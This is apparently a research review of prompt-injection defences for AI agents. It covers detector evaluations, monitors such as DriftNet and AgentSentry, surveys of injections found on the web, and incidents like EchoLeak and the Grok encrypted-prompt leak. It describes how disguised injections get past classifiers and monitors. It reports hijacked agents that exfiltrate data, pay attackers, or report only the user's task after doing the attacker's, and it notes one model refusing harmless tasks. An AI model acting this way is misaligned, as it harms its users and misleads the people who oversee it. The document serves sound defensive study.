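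In the second phase, a blocklist stopped contestants from reusing earlier attacks or close paraphrases of them. The text classifiers caught 42.5% to 48.7% of the new attacks that triggered the tool, while the versions of TaskTracker caught 89.6% to 99.8%. This is the most direct evidence that a probe can catch deliberately disguised injections that a text classifier misses. No submission beat all the defences together on GPT-4o-mini, but the organisers had strengthened several defences at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

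Evading detection also seemed to make attacks weaker. In the first phase, flagged emails triggered the tool about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for emails the detectors missed. Contestants may have had to soften their instructions to avoid detection.

These results probably overstate how well the combinations work. The organisers set the thresholds so that the detectors raised no false alarms on a collection of synthetic emails, but a real inbox is full of legitimate instructions that could trigger them. The replayed attacks were also fixed, and people had written many of them to beat a single defence. In the first phase, when contestants had to beat every defence at once, about one team in six succeeded on the level with the stolen figure.

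## Monitors that judge the agent's sequence of actions

An injection may read as ordinary text and still cause an action that doesn't fit the user's request, such as adding a stranger as a payment recipient when the user asked only about loan fees. Monitors of the agent's behaviour look for that mismatch. Users can't rely on the agent's final reply to reveal such an action. Lee, Kim and Lee found in *Will the User Ever Know?* (August 2026) that a hijacked agent can carry out the attacker's task and then report only the task the user asked for.

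### How DriftNet scores a run

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents a trained classifier that detects whether an injection hijacked a run and which steps it affected. The classifier needs only the run's log and a record of the user's organisation and contacts, so it also works with agents whose internal states are hidden.

For each step, DriftNet combines the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the call's arguments and the tool's output into one piece of text. An existing language model converts this text into 768 numbers. DriftNet adds four numbers that describe the arguments, for example whether they contain an email or web address outside the user's known contacts and organisation. These four don't depend on the tool's output, so they change only when the agent does something unusual.

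A small neural network with 1.8 million parameters then reads all the steps together. A payment at step five may look suspicious only in the light of a web page the agent read at step three. The network gives the whole run a probability of having been hijacked, and DriftNet flags the run if this exceeds 0.5. It also gives each step one of four labels:

- **Benign:** the step serves the user's task.
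- **Injection point:** the tool output contains an instruction that the agent goes on to follow.
- **Hijacked:** the action serves the attacker.
- **Failed injection:** the tool output contains an instruction that the agent refuses.

The loan example comes from DriftNet's training data. The agent looked up the fees, and the tool output included a false company policy. The address features stayed at zero for that step because the agent had only asked about fees. At the next step, the agent added an outside address as a payment recipient, and the features changed. The correct labels are "injection point" for the lookup and "hijacked" for the new recipient. An operator could use them to identify which source to distrust and which action to undo. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a tool for similar investigations. The tool starts from one anomalous call and works back through the log to the source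 of the injection.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet on 1,722 runs of tasks that did not appear in training. They compared it with a simple classifier that used six features, including counts of outside recipients and suspicious keywords.

| Type of run | Runs | Flagged by DriftNet | Flagged by simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step after the injection hijacked | 450 | 99.8% | 90.2% |
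| One or two steps hijacked, then recovery | 208 | 98.6% | 11.1% |
| One step hijacked after a delay | 117 | 93.2% | 17.1% |
| Injection resisted | 218 | 0% | 17.0% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 204 | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| Ordinary | 525 | 1.5% | 9.0% |

DriftNet also found the exact injection point in 98.7% of the hijacked runs. If these rates held in practice and 2% of runs were hijacked, about 58% of its alarms would be real.

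Changing the threshold would fix few of the remaining errors. Of the 12 hijacked runs that DriftNet missed, 11 scored below 0.12, and 12 of its 14 false alarms scored above 0.99. In 11 of the misses, the hijacked agent acted only within the user's own systems, for example by freezing a card or moving an email, so the address features did not change. In nine of the misses, the supposed injection point contained no readable instruction, which suggests errors in the data.

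### What DriftNet may have learned from its data

DriftNet's training and test runs come from a dataset that Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) describe in *AgentDrift*. The dataset contains 12,536 short runs involving email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. Llama 3.3 70B wrote each run as a complete script, including the tool outputs, the agent's reasoning and the labels, so no agent carried out the runs. The researchers checked 1,200 runs by hand and found 99.6% of the labels correct.

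The data include 1,500 resisted injections so that a detector would have to check whether the agent went on to serve the attacker, not just recognise attack text. But when the agent resists in these scripts, its reasoning explains why, in 54 words on average. This explanation is an easier clue, and DriftNet receives it as input. A real agent may ignore an injection without mentioning it, so DriftNet's perfect result on resisted injections may not carry over.

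The names in the scripts are another clue, because the way the researchers ran the generation jobs left most of the fictional users in only one type of run. Looking up the user in the training data correctly classified 86.9% of DriftNet's test runs, compared with 55.0% for always answering "not hijacked". Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that DriftNet may have benefited from this, but point out that the name doesn't help identify which step contains the injection.

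Abbasi and colleagues found that their own detectors did about as well when no test user appeared in training, so names mattered little. The bigger problem was that each type of run had its own writing style. For example, the word "2026" appeared in 74.2% of ordinary training runs but only 4.6% of hijacked ones. A classifier based only on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, so a detector can score almost perfectly there without evaluating the agent's actions.

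### Unfamiliar tools and attacks

Pinjari and Saint-Germain had not released DriftNet's code or weights, so Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt its architecture. Their version did not read the agent's stated reasoning. It had an AUROC of 0.998 on AgentDrift, and 0.904 to 0.959 when they left one of the five subject areas out of training and tested on it. However, the threshold did not transfer well to the omitted areas. The detection rate, about 80% on areas included in training, fell to 34.5% on banking and 62.0% on email, while the false-positive rate on web browsing rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.

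The rebuilt detector did no better than chance on recorded runs from AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.481. Its AUROC reached 0.956 when the researchers trained it on other AgentDojo tasks, so the architecture can detect hijacking in that benchmark, but the detector had not learned a general sign of hijacking from its earlier training. The original DriftNet might do better because it has more information, but its developers tested it only on AgentDrift.

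New tools are a particular problem for anomaly detectors that rely on the order of tool calls. Abbasi and colleagues trained a neural network on sequences of tool names and a few features such as the length of the run. When they hid all the tool names at test time, as if every tool were new, its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some names at random during training kept the false-positive rate between 5.3% and 7.0%.

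Their trained detectors also relied on the length of tool outputs, which an attacker can influence. Changing the length of the injected output cut the rebuilt DriftNet's detection rate from 79.6% to 53.1%, and the tool-sequence detector's from 68.2% to zero. The researchers did not check whether the altered injections would still have controlled an agent.

AlignmentCheck, the language-model monitor that compares actions with the user's request, performed much better after the change of benchmark. It was not trained on either dataset, yet its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. With Llama, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of harmless ones, so if 2% of runs were hijacked, only one alarm in ten would be real. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% and 3.8%, so about one alarm in three would be real at the same hijacking rate. These figures may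 slightly overstate its performance because Meta, its developer, had already evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo.

### How AgentSentry reruns a step

DriftNet's developers tested it on completed logs, when a payment would already have gone through. AgentSentry checks the agent's next action before it happens. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, which they first released in February, ask whether the agent would still propose the same action if someone removed the instructions from the material it had just read. Each time a tool returns something, the software goes through these steps:

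1. It saves the agent's state and records the action the agent proposes.
2. It replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether the material is trying to direct the agent. The model quotes any passages that do so and names the action they call for.
3. It removes the quoted passages and runs the model again, once with the user's request and once with the fixed question.
4. It compares the proposed actions, including the tool and every argument.
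5. If the comparison points to an injection, the agent continues from the cleaned material.

No tool runs during these checks. MELON also reruns the agent without the user's request, but AgentSentry's most important comparison keeps the request and changes only the material.

Let p be the share of reruns in which the model proposes a given action again. For the agent's proposed action, AgentSentry calculates

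L = p(user's request, original material) − p(user's request, cleaned material)

AgentSentry calculates a second score, M, in the same way for the action named in step 2, using the fixed question in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if both scores are above zero. In the tests, each condition had only one run, so an action either recurred or did not. AgentSentry can also raise an alarm when the influence of outside material grows over several tool outputs, or when the agent proposes an action that an earlier check traced to an injection.

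In one test, a user asked the agent to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to forward the user's email. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and creating the event. It still proposed both actions when the instruction was removed, so AgentSentry allowed them. The agent then proposed reading the user's unread email. AgentSentry blocked this action because the agent didn't propose it with the instruction removed, and the agent finished scheduling the lunch.

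### Results, delay and cost

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested AgentSentry on all 949 AgentDojo security cases with each of three models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. Without a defence, three types of static attack succeeded 26% to 39% of the time on average. None succeeded with AgentSentry, which interfered with 2.1% to 5.2% of harmless tasks.

In the office setting with Qwen3-Max, the agent completed 92.3% of attacked tasks when the full system cleaned the material and let it continue, but only 55.4% when an alarm ended the task. TraceAegis, a novelty detector that learns rules from logs of normal runs, also kept average attack success below 3% in the researchers' tests, but it interfered with 34% to 36% of harmless tasks. Such a detector can easily mistake unusual steps in normal work for an attack.

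The reruns roughly double the time and cost of a task. The table gives averages for Qwen3-Max, where tokens measure how much text the model processed.

| | Without defence | With AgentSentry |
|---|---|---|
| Time, harmless tasks | 17.1 seconds | 38.0 seconds |
| Time, attacked tasks | 26.4 seconds | 50.1 seconds |
| Model calls, harmless tasks | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Model calls, attacked tasks | 4.5 | 9.6 |
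| Tokens, harmless tasks | 4,654 | 11,698 |
| Tokens, attacked tasks | 13,797 | 27,480 |

The figures for harmless tasks matter most to an operator, since most tasks involve no attack. Running AgentSentry only before risky actions could save money, but it might then miss influence that builds up gradually.

AgentSentry did less well in tasks designed to delay an injection's effect, store the injection in the agent's memory or spread it over several documents. In these, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry interfered with 9 of 96 harmless tasks.

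AgentSentry's developers also tested it against attacks designed around its known mechanisms. It stopped 17 of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent. Both attacks that got past it supplied a false recipient as an ordinary-looking fact. The result is encouraging, but with so few cases the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 33%, and the developers chose the attacks themselves. Pinjari and Saint-Germain say that DriftNet's robustness to an attacker who knows about it is unmeasured.

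### An invoice with a changed account number

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice stored in a file, and an attacker has changed the account number in that file. The agent opens the file, reads the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, and calls the payment tool. It makes the same calls in the same order as it would have with the original file and pays the right amount, but the money goes to the attacker. The file contains no instructions, and the agent has done what the user asked.

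A monitor that records only the names and order of calls, as pH did, can't distinguish the altered invoice from the genuine one. Reading the arguments and tool outputs generally helps. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors on about 4,400 agent sessions. A neural network given tool names and surface details such as response length had an AUROC of 0.640, while the same type of network given the content of the arguments and responses reached 0.917. But in one test run, the network with access to content detected only 36.8% of attacks that altered just the arguments, compared with 86.9% of those that altered both arguments and responses. Zavrak suggests that a single substituted value may fall within normal variation. Account numbers are especially hard to check this way because one string of digits looks much like another.

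DriftNet would probably miss the changed account too. Its address features detect email and web addresses, not account numbers, and the text would describe a normal invoice followed by a normal payment. Its training data even include genuine invoices as examples of harmless runs that look suspicious. DriftNet did catch 98.7% of attacks in a category called "parameter manipulation", in which the agent is supposed to call the correct tool with corrupted arguments. But more than half of the runs in that category sent something to an outside email address, which is much easier to notice.

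AlignmentCheck receives the user's request and the payment, but not the invoice. Paying a supplier fits the request, so nothing in its input shows that the payment is wrong unless the user stated the correct account number. Adding the invoice would not help, because the payment matches the false account number on it.

AgentSentry compares every argument, but only across its own reruns of the agent. The altered invoice contains no instruction for AgentSentry to remove, so the cleaned version is the same as the original and the agent proposes the same payment again. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning the agent "does not adjudicate the truth of a plausible field value".

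To detect the change, a monitor needs a record of the supplier's account from a source the attacker can't edit, such as earlier payments or the company's list of approved suppliers. A simple rule could then compare the two account numbers without a language model. *Praetor*, one of the systems in Abbasi and colleagues' audit, already checks the arguments of calls as well as their order, and its evaluation included adaptive attackers. But any such check is limited by its reference data. A new supplier has no payment history, and an existing one may really have changed banks, so a mismatch is a reason to contact the supplier through a known phone number before paying.

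## Injections found on live websites and in products

Laboratory tests show that disguised injections can get past detectors, but not how often real attackers disguise them. Searches of the public web have mostly found crude injections, partly because the searches target them.

### What the April 2026 survey found

Khodayari and colleagues ran the most detailed search. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), taken from about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, to find pages that Common Crawl misses.

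Running trained detectors on so many pages would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers searched for phrases. They collected phrases from published attacks and industry reports and swapped in synonyms for the main words, which gave them 3,963 phrases. The search returned 31,206 matches. Some were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection, so two reviewers grouped similar matches and checked them, partly by hand. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts.

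The table shows what these injections were for. Some had more than one aim.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keeping AI systems from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
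| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Site operators had put 78.4% of the injections on their own sites, often to deter or detect automated visitors. Few of these operators resemble the attacker in the laboratory studies, who wants an agent to act against its user. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. About two thirds of the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

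To test whether the injections worked, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages that together contained 100 different injections. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs.

| Form of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
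| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models were the easiest to manipulate, following 8.0% of the injections in plain text. Khodayari and colleagues think plain text is riskier because it removes the evidence that a passage was hidden. Models sometimes failed because a page was too long, but this explains only part of the difference between HTML and plain text. Leaving out those failures raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the 3.9% for plain text. The comparison isn't exact, because small models also failed most often on long pages.

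The models seldom warned the user. Closed models such as GPT pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs, and small open models did so in 4.8%. In six runs, a model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway. The test covered only summaries, so the rates may differ for agents that use tools.

### Hidden from people but obvious to a detector

At least 87% of the injections were invisible to a person viewing the page. Most of these were in places that browsers never display, such as HTTP headers (technical details that a server sends with a page) or comments in the page's code. Others were on the page but in tiny letters, in the background colour or behind another element. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, they could see only 236 injections.

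Hiding text from people does not make it look ordinary to a detector that reads the page's code. Nearly all of these injections (99%) told the model to abandon its task, and trained classifiers catch that kind of wording best. Hiding them may even help a defender, since Khodayari and colleagues suggest treating invisibility as a warning sign. A camouflaged injection can be fully visible while both the reader and the detector mistake it for part of the document.

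Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found more injections in the open. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) reports that 37.8% of the injections in the group's data were in visible plain text. These weren't necessarily camouflaged. One was in a page footer, where few people would look, and most of the injections in the data relied on familiar tricks such as claiming special authority.

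Google's researchers also found little sophistication in the injections they found. For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), they searched several Common Crawl snapshots for known injection phrases, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches, most of which were educational material. The remaining injections were mainly pranks, attempts to influence AI recommendations, and messages meant to help or deter AI systems. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no count, so the increase could be from a very small base.

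*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports the largest count from autumn 2026. It comes from Signals Corps, a company that sells security for AI agents, and no public body appears to have published a comparable count in that period. The study examined the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September crawl. Of the 7,959 sites that addressed AI systems in a header, almost all pointed them to another file or service. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those were pranks. A detector that relied on header names would have wrongly flagged 910 other sites, about 30 for every site that attempted an injection.

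### Why these searches undercount disguised injections

Suppose a set of web pages contains 100 blunt injections and 100 disguised ones. Researchers survey the pages with a detector that catches 95% of the blunt injections and 10% of the disguised ones, close to the rates Pai measured for Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Present | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 100 | 95 |
| Disguised | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 105 |
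| Share disguised | 50% | 9.5% |

The survey misses almost half of the injections and makes disguised ones look rare. It would also understate growth in the total. If the number of disguised injections doubled to 200, the true total would rise by 50%, but the survey's count would rise by less than 10%, from 105 to 115.

Manual review doesn't solve this, because reviewers see only what the detector has already found. A researcher who knew the detection rate for disguised injections could estimate their total by dividing the 10 found by that rate. But the rate for real disguised injections is unknown, and the estimate depends heavily on it. A rate of 10% would imply 100 injections, while 5% would imply 200. If the detector can't catch a certain kind of injection at all, researchers can't correct the count for it.

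A phrase search misses any injection that avoids the phrases. Many of the phrases in the April survey were orders to ignore earlier instructions, so it is unsurprising that 99% of the injections it found tried to override the model's task. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound and say they may have missed implicit, obfuscated and non-English injections. A site could also show its injection only to AI agents and send Common Crawl a clean page. The survey is good evidence that blunt injections are widespread, but it doesn't show that disguised ones are rare.

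Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their main detector looked for text that a person couldn't see, then used a language model to judge whether the applicant had hidden it to influence automated screening. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%. Over 90% of these contained no instructions, only material such as extra skills or invented experience, so a search for phrases could miss them.

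The researchers also tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 had confirmed injections. PromptGuard caught five and PromptArmor seven. Data Sentinel caught 87, but it also flagged over 90% of the harmless résumés, so fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. A list of skills reads the same whether or not the applicant hid it, so a detector that receives only the text has little evidence to tell the two cases apart. The researchers' own detector did better because it compared the text people see with the text software reads.

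That detector also has a blind spot, because it can't find manipulative text in plain view. It may miss some hidden text too. In one part of the study, the researchers inspected 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both this detector and a second one had passed, and found nothing hidden. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 1,800 résumés, which is more than twice as many as the two detectors had flagged in that part of the study.

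Many of these applicants may not have been thinking of language models. Some were already hiding keywords in 2019, when most screening software just matched words. In the collection that goes back to 2019, the share of résumés with hidden content rose from 0.6–0.8% to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in late 2025. The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of being caught caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation.

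### Evidence of criminal use

Criminals have begun to use injections, although the evidence comes from security companies, which benefit when customers take the threat seriously. Unit 42 found a page advertising fake military glasses that contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a real ad-review system.

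Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes two campaigns that the company Zscaler discovered. In one, a site posing as the documentation for a Python library contained instructions for AI coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested its own agent on the site with each of 26 models, and four paid. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included text telling agents that it was the genuine site. Two models accepted this claim, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison.

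The fake documentation is closer to camouflage than most of the injections the surveys found. Paying for a licence key is a plausible step in setting up software, and the site tried the same scam on human developers, which fits OpenAI's comparison of injections to social engineering. But the criminals also hid their instructions from people, which could help a detector spot them. Zscaler ran its tests in isolation, so they don't show that any real user's agent paid.

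Criminals who can't write injections themselves can now buy tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, reports that sellers on underground forums offer programs that put injections into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, from about $150 a month. Most samples depend on invisible text, though the calendar tool presents its injection as a meeting agenda. Proofpoint considers the tools experimental and thinks most criminals still prefer to deceive people because that works well.

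### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the clearest public example of a disguised injection defeating a commercial detector. Copilot can search a company's emails and files on an employee's behalf. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal confidential data by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to click on anything, but if they later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, Copilot could pass internal information to the attacker.

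Microsoft used a classifier to screen for injections. According to Reddy and Gujral, the classifier would have flagged a blunt command, but it missed this email because it was worded like an ordinary business request to the recipient. Safeguards meant to stop Copilot from sending data to an outside address also failed.

Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in early 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and disclosed it in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system, but researchers did this to demonstrate the flaw.

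EchoLeak shows that camouflage can work outside the laboratory, but one successful email is not enough to estimate how many similar emails the classifier would have caught.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that exposed data in connected Gmail accounts. The instructions were in an email but were invisible to its recipient. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have detected the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after learning of it.

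### Grok and Copilot in August 2026

SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (August 2026) describes a flaw in Grok, xAI's chatbot, that Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa discovered. If a user asked Grok to summarise a web page containing an attacker's encrypted instructions, Grok could send the attacker the user's chats and personal information. The researchers believe the encryption hid the instructions from safeguards that scan incoming text.

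Encrypted instructions exploit a different weakness from EchoLeak, where the classifier received readable text and classified it as harmless. A novelty detector might flag encrypted text because it looks nothing like normal writing, but it might also flag harmless codes and data. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported on 20 August that Grok was still leaking data, although xAI had known about the problem since June. It is unclear whether xAI has since fixed it.

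The other flaw affected Microsoft's Copilot. Kantra (2026), in *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*, reports that clicking an attacker's link could expose a user's email, calendar and chat history. Kantra says the flaw was in Copilot Personal, the free consumer version, while Ars Technica names the business version. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), lists both.

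In this case, the safeguard on outgoing data failed. According to the German site famesystems, the leak looked like normal traffic to security software. A web page could also plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they remained even after a password change. The security company Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix on 18 August 2026. It is not known how many users, if any, lost data in the meantime.

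## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

A company can accept that some injections will fool its agent, and limit what the agent can do once deceived. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) takes this position. It argues that the most effective real-world attacks now resemble social engineering (manipulating people by deceit) more than blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions.

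OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It listed ordinary office chores along with a request for the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside "compliance" system, and it claimed that the assistant already had permission. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on a new employee process.

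OpenAI says that filters screening an agent's inputs usually miss attacks this well developed. It says detecting one becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. The post gives no detection rates, but Pai's tests and the false refund statements tested at Amazon support the claim. The web surveys that found mostly crude injections don't contradict it, because OpenAI is describing the most effective attacks, not the most common ones.

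OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it uses software to cap refunds and flag likely phishing emails. The cap limits the loss however convincing the lie is. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls would apply to a human in the same job, and to build those.

### Sources and sinks

OpenAI decides where to put controls using source-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security. An attacker needs both a source and a sink. A source is any way for an outsider to influence the system, such as a web page the agent reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool.

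An agent that reads strangers' web pages but can only display text to its user has a source and no sink, so a hijacker could not use the agent to send anything out. An agent that can send email but reads only its user's own words has a sink and no source. If one agent does both, a web page can influence an email, and the designer needs a safeguard somewhere between reading the page and sending the email.

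This analysis treats all outside content as potentially hostile, so it does not depend on recognising a hostile page. But useful work often connects a source to a sink, so a designer can't simply forbid the combination. An agent that answers email, for example, has to read a stranger's message and then send a reply. OpenAI says it aims to prevent dangerous actions, and transfers of potentially sensitive information, from happening silently or without appropriate safeguards.

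### How Safe Url checks a link

Most of the attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to make it send private information from a conversation to a third party. In most of the cases OpenAI knows of, the model refuses because of its training, and a safeguard called Safe Url handles cases where the model is persuaded.

Loading a web page sends its address to the site's operator. If an attacker gets the agent to load an address with the user's private data written into it, the operator can read the data in the site's logs. The user may notice nothing, because the agent might load the address in the background as an image or a link preview. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the check:

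1. A separate crawler records addresses it finds on the public web. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the record.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it. An address that was public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.
4. If it is missing, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and asks before opening it.

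OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites too weak on its own, partly because many reputable sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

Safe Url still interrupts some legitimate work. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a car search link that includes the user's home city, London. The user may want to open the link, but doing so tells the service where they live. ChatGPT also requests confirmation for every link to sites that opt out of OpenAI's catalogue.

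The same mechanism covers page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser and searches and page visits in Deep Research, the feature affected by ShadowLeak. Small applications that ChatGPT creates run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can detect unexpected communication and ask the user for consent.

The guarantee covers only data leaking through the address itself. According to OpenAI, it does not ensure that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions. Neither post reports how many leaks Safe Url stops or how often it interrupts harmless browsing. Safeguards on outgoing data can also have flaws, as Microsoft's did in both EchoLeak and the Copilot flaw fixed in August 2026.

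### CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides which actions to take. A privileged language model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program. A quarantined language model, which has no tools, extracts or summarises what the plan needs from outside material. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.

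*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and message him about a meeting. The plan is to read the channel, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the message. If someone in the channel has posted an instruction to delete a file, it may fool the quarantined model, but the plan contains no deletion step and the quarantined model can't add one.

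The attacker could instead post a false address for Bob. The plan would then run as written and send the message to the attacker. To prevent this, the interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against security policies written by the operator. A policy might forbid sending a message to any address from an untrusted source, or sending a private document to someone not allowed to read it.

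The policies have to be chosen carefully. One rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids a payment if untrusted data influenced the recipient or the amount. This rule would stop the payment to the altered invoice's account, but it would also block payment of a genuine invoice whose details come from an untrusted file. To allow such payments, the operator has to add an exception, such as a list of approved suppliers, or ask the user.

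*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while the agent completed a comparable share of tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) give more detailed figures on newer models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which adapts AgentDojo for teams of agents. A coordinating agent receives the user's request and passes parts of it to specialists, such as one for email and one for the calendar. The table shows attack success over 949 cases per model.

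| Model | No defence | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL crossed a boundary between agents. In one, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites, and one site contained an injection. The coordinator's planning model never received the injection, but the coordinator's program copied material from the site into its message to the Slack agent. That agent treated the message as its user's request, so its planner processed the injection as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their extension, Multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter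 blocks any instruction that contains a tool's output.

The researchers switched off CaMeL's security policies for these tests, so the low rates come from the fixed plan alone. A fixed plan suits AgentDojo because the attacker's goal there usually requires a tool call the user never asked for. Without the policies, CaMeL would not stop a planned call that contains a false value. If the plan branches depending on what a page contains, untrusted data can also determine which branch runs.

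No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of general robustness. CaMeL's protection should depend less on how an attack is worded, because no wording can add a step to a plan the model has already written.

### What a fixed plan costs

An ordinary agent can look at a search result and work out how it is organised. CaMeL's planner can't see tool outputs, so it needs to know their format in advance to write a program that handles them. The researchers therefore added a description of each tool's output format to both test environments.

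Even so, the agents completed fewer tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across the five models. The two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the strongest two. Better models seem to write better plans, although the losses did not shrink steadily with ability. On the AgentDojo tasks, Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless requests, perhaps because the environment resembled a security test.

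CaMeL can also waste work, because it checks each policy only when the agent reaches the relevant tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team's agent that investigates an alert at length and then fails at the last step because it lacks approval to disconnect a computer. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a finite-state machine and checks it before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner receives an example of the violation and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT also supports rules about a whole run, such as requiring that every open incident ticket eventually be closed. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

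### Passing on only the fields a task needs

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, let the agent plan as it goes but give it much less to read. They noticed that tools often return far more than a task requires. An agent that needs only a contact's email address may also receive their phone number, postal address and comments, any of which could contain an injection.

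Before each tool call, a language model specifies the data the call should return, including its format and logical limits. An email address has a recognisable pattern, a date can follow the form YYYY-MM-DD, and an age might have to fall between 0 and 120. After the call, the model extracts only the data that meet this description, and the rest never reaches the agent. PARSE, by contrast, rewrites a document and passes on the whole text.

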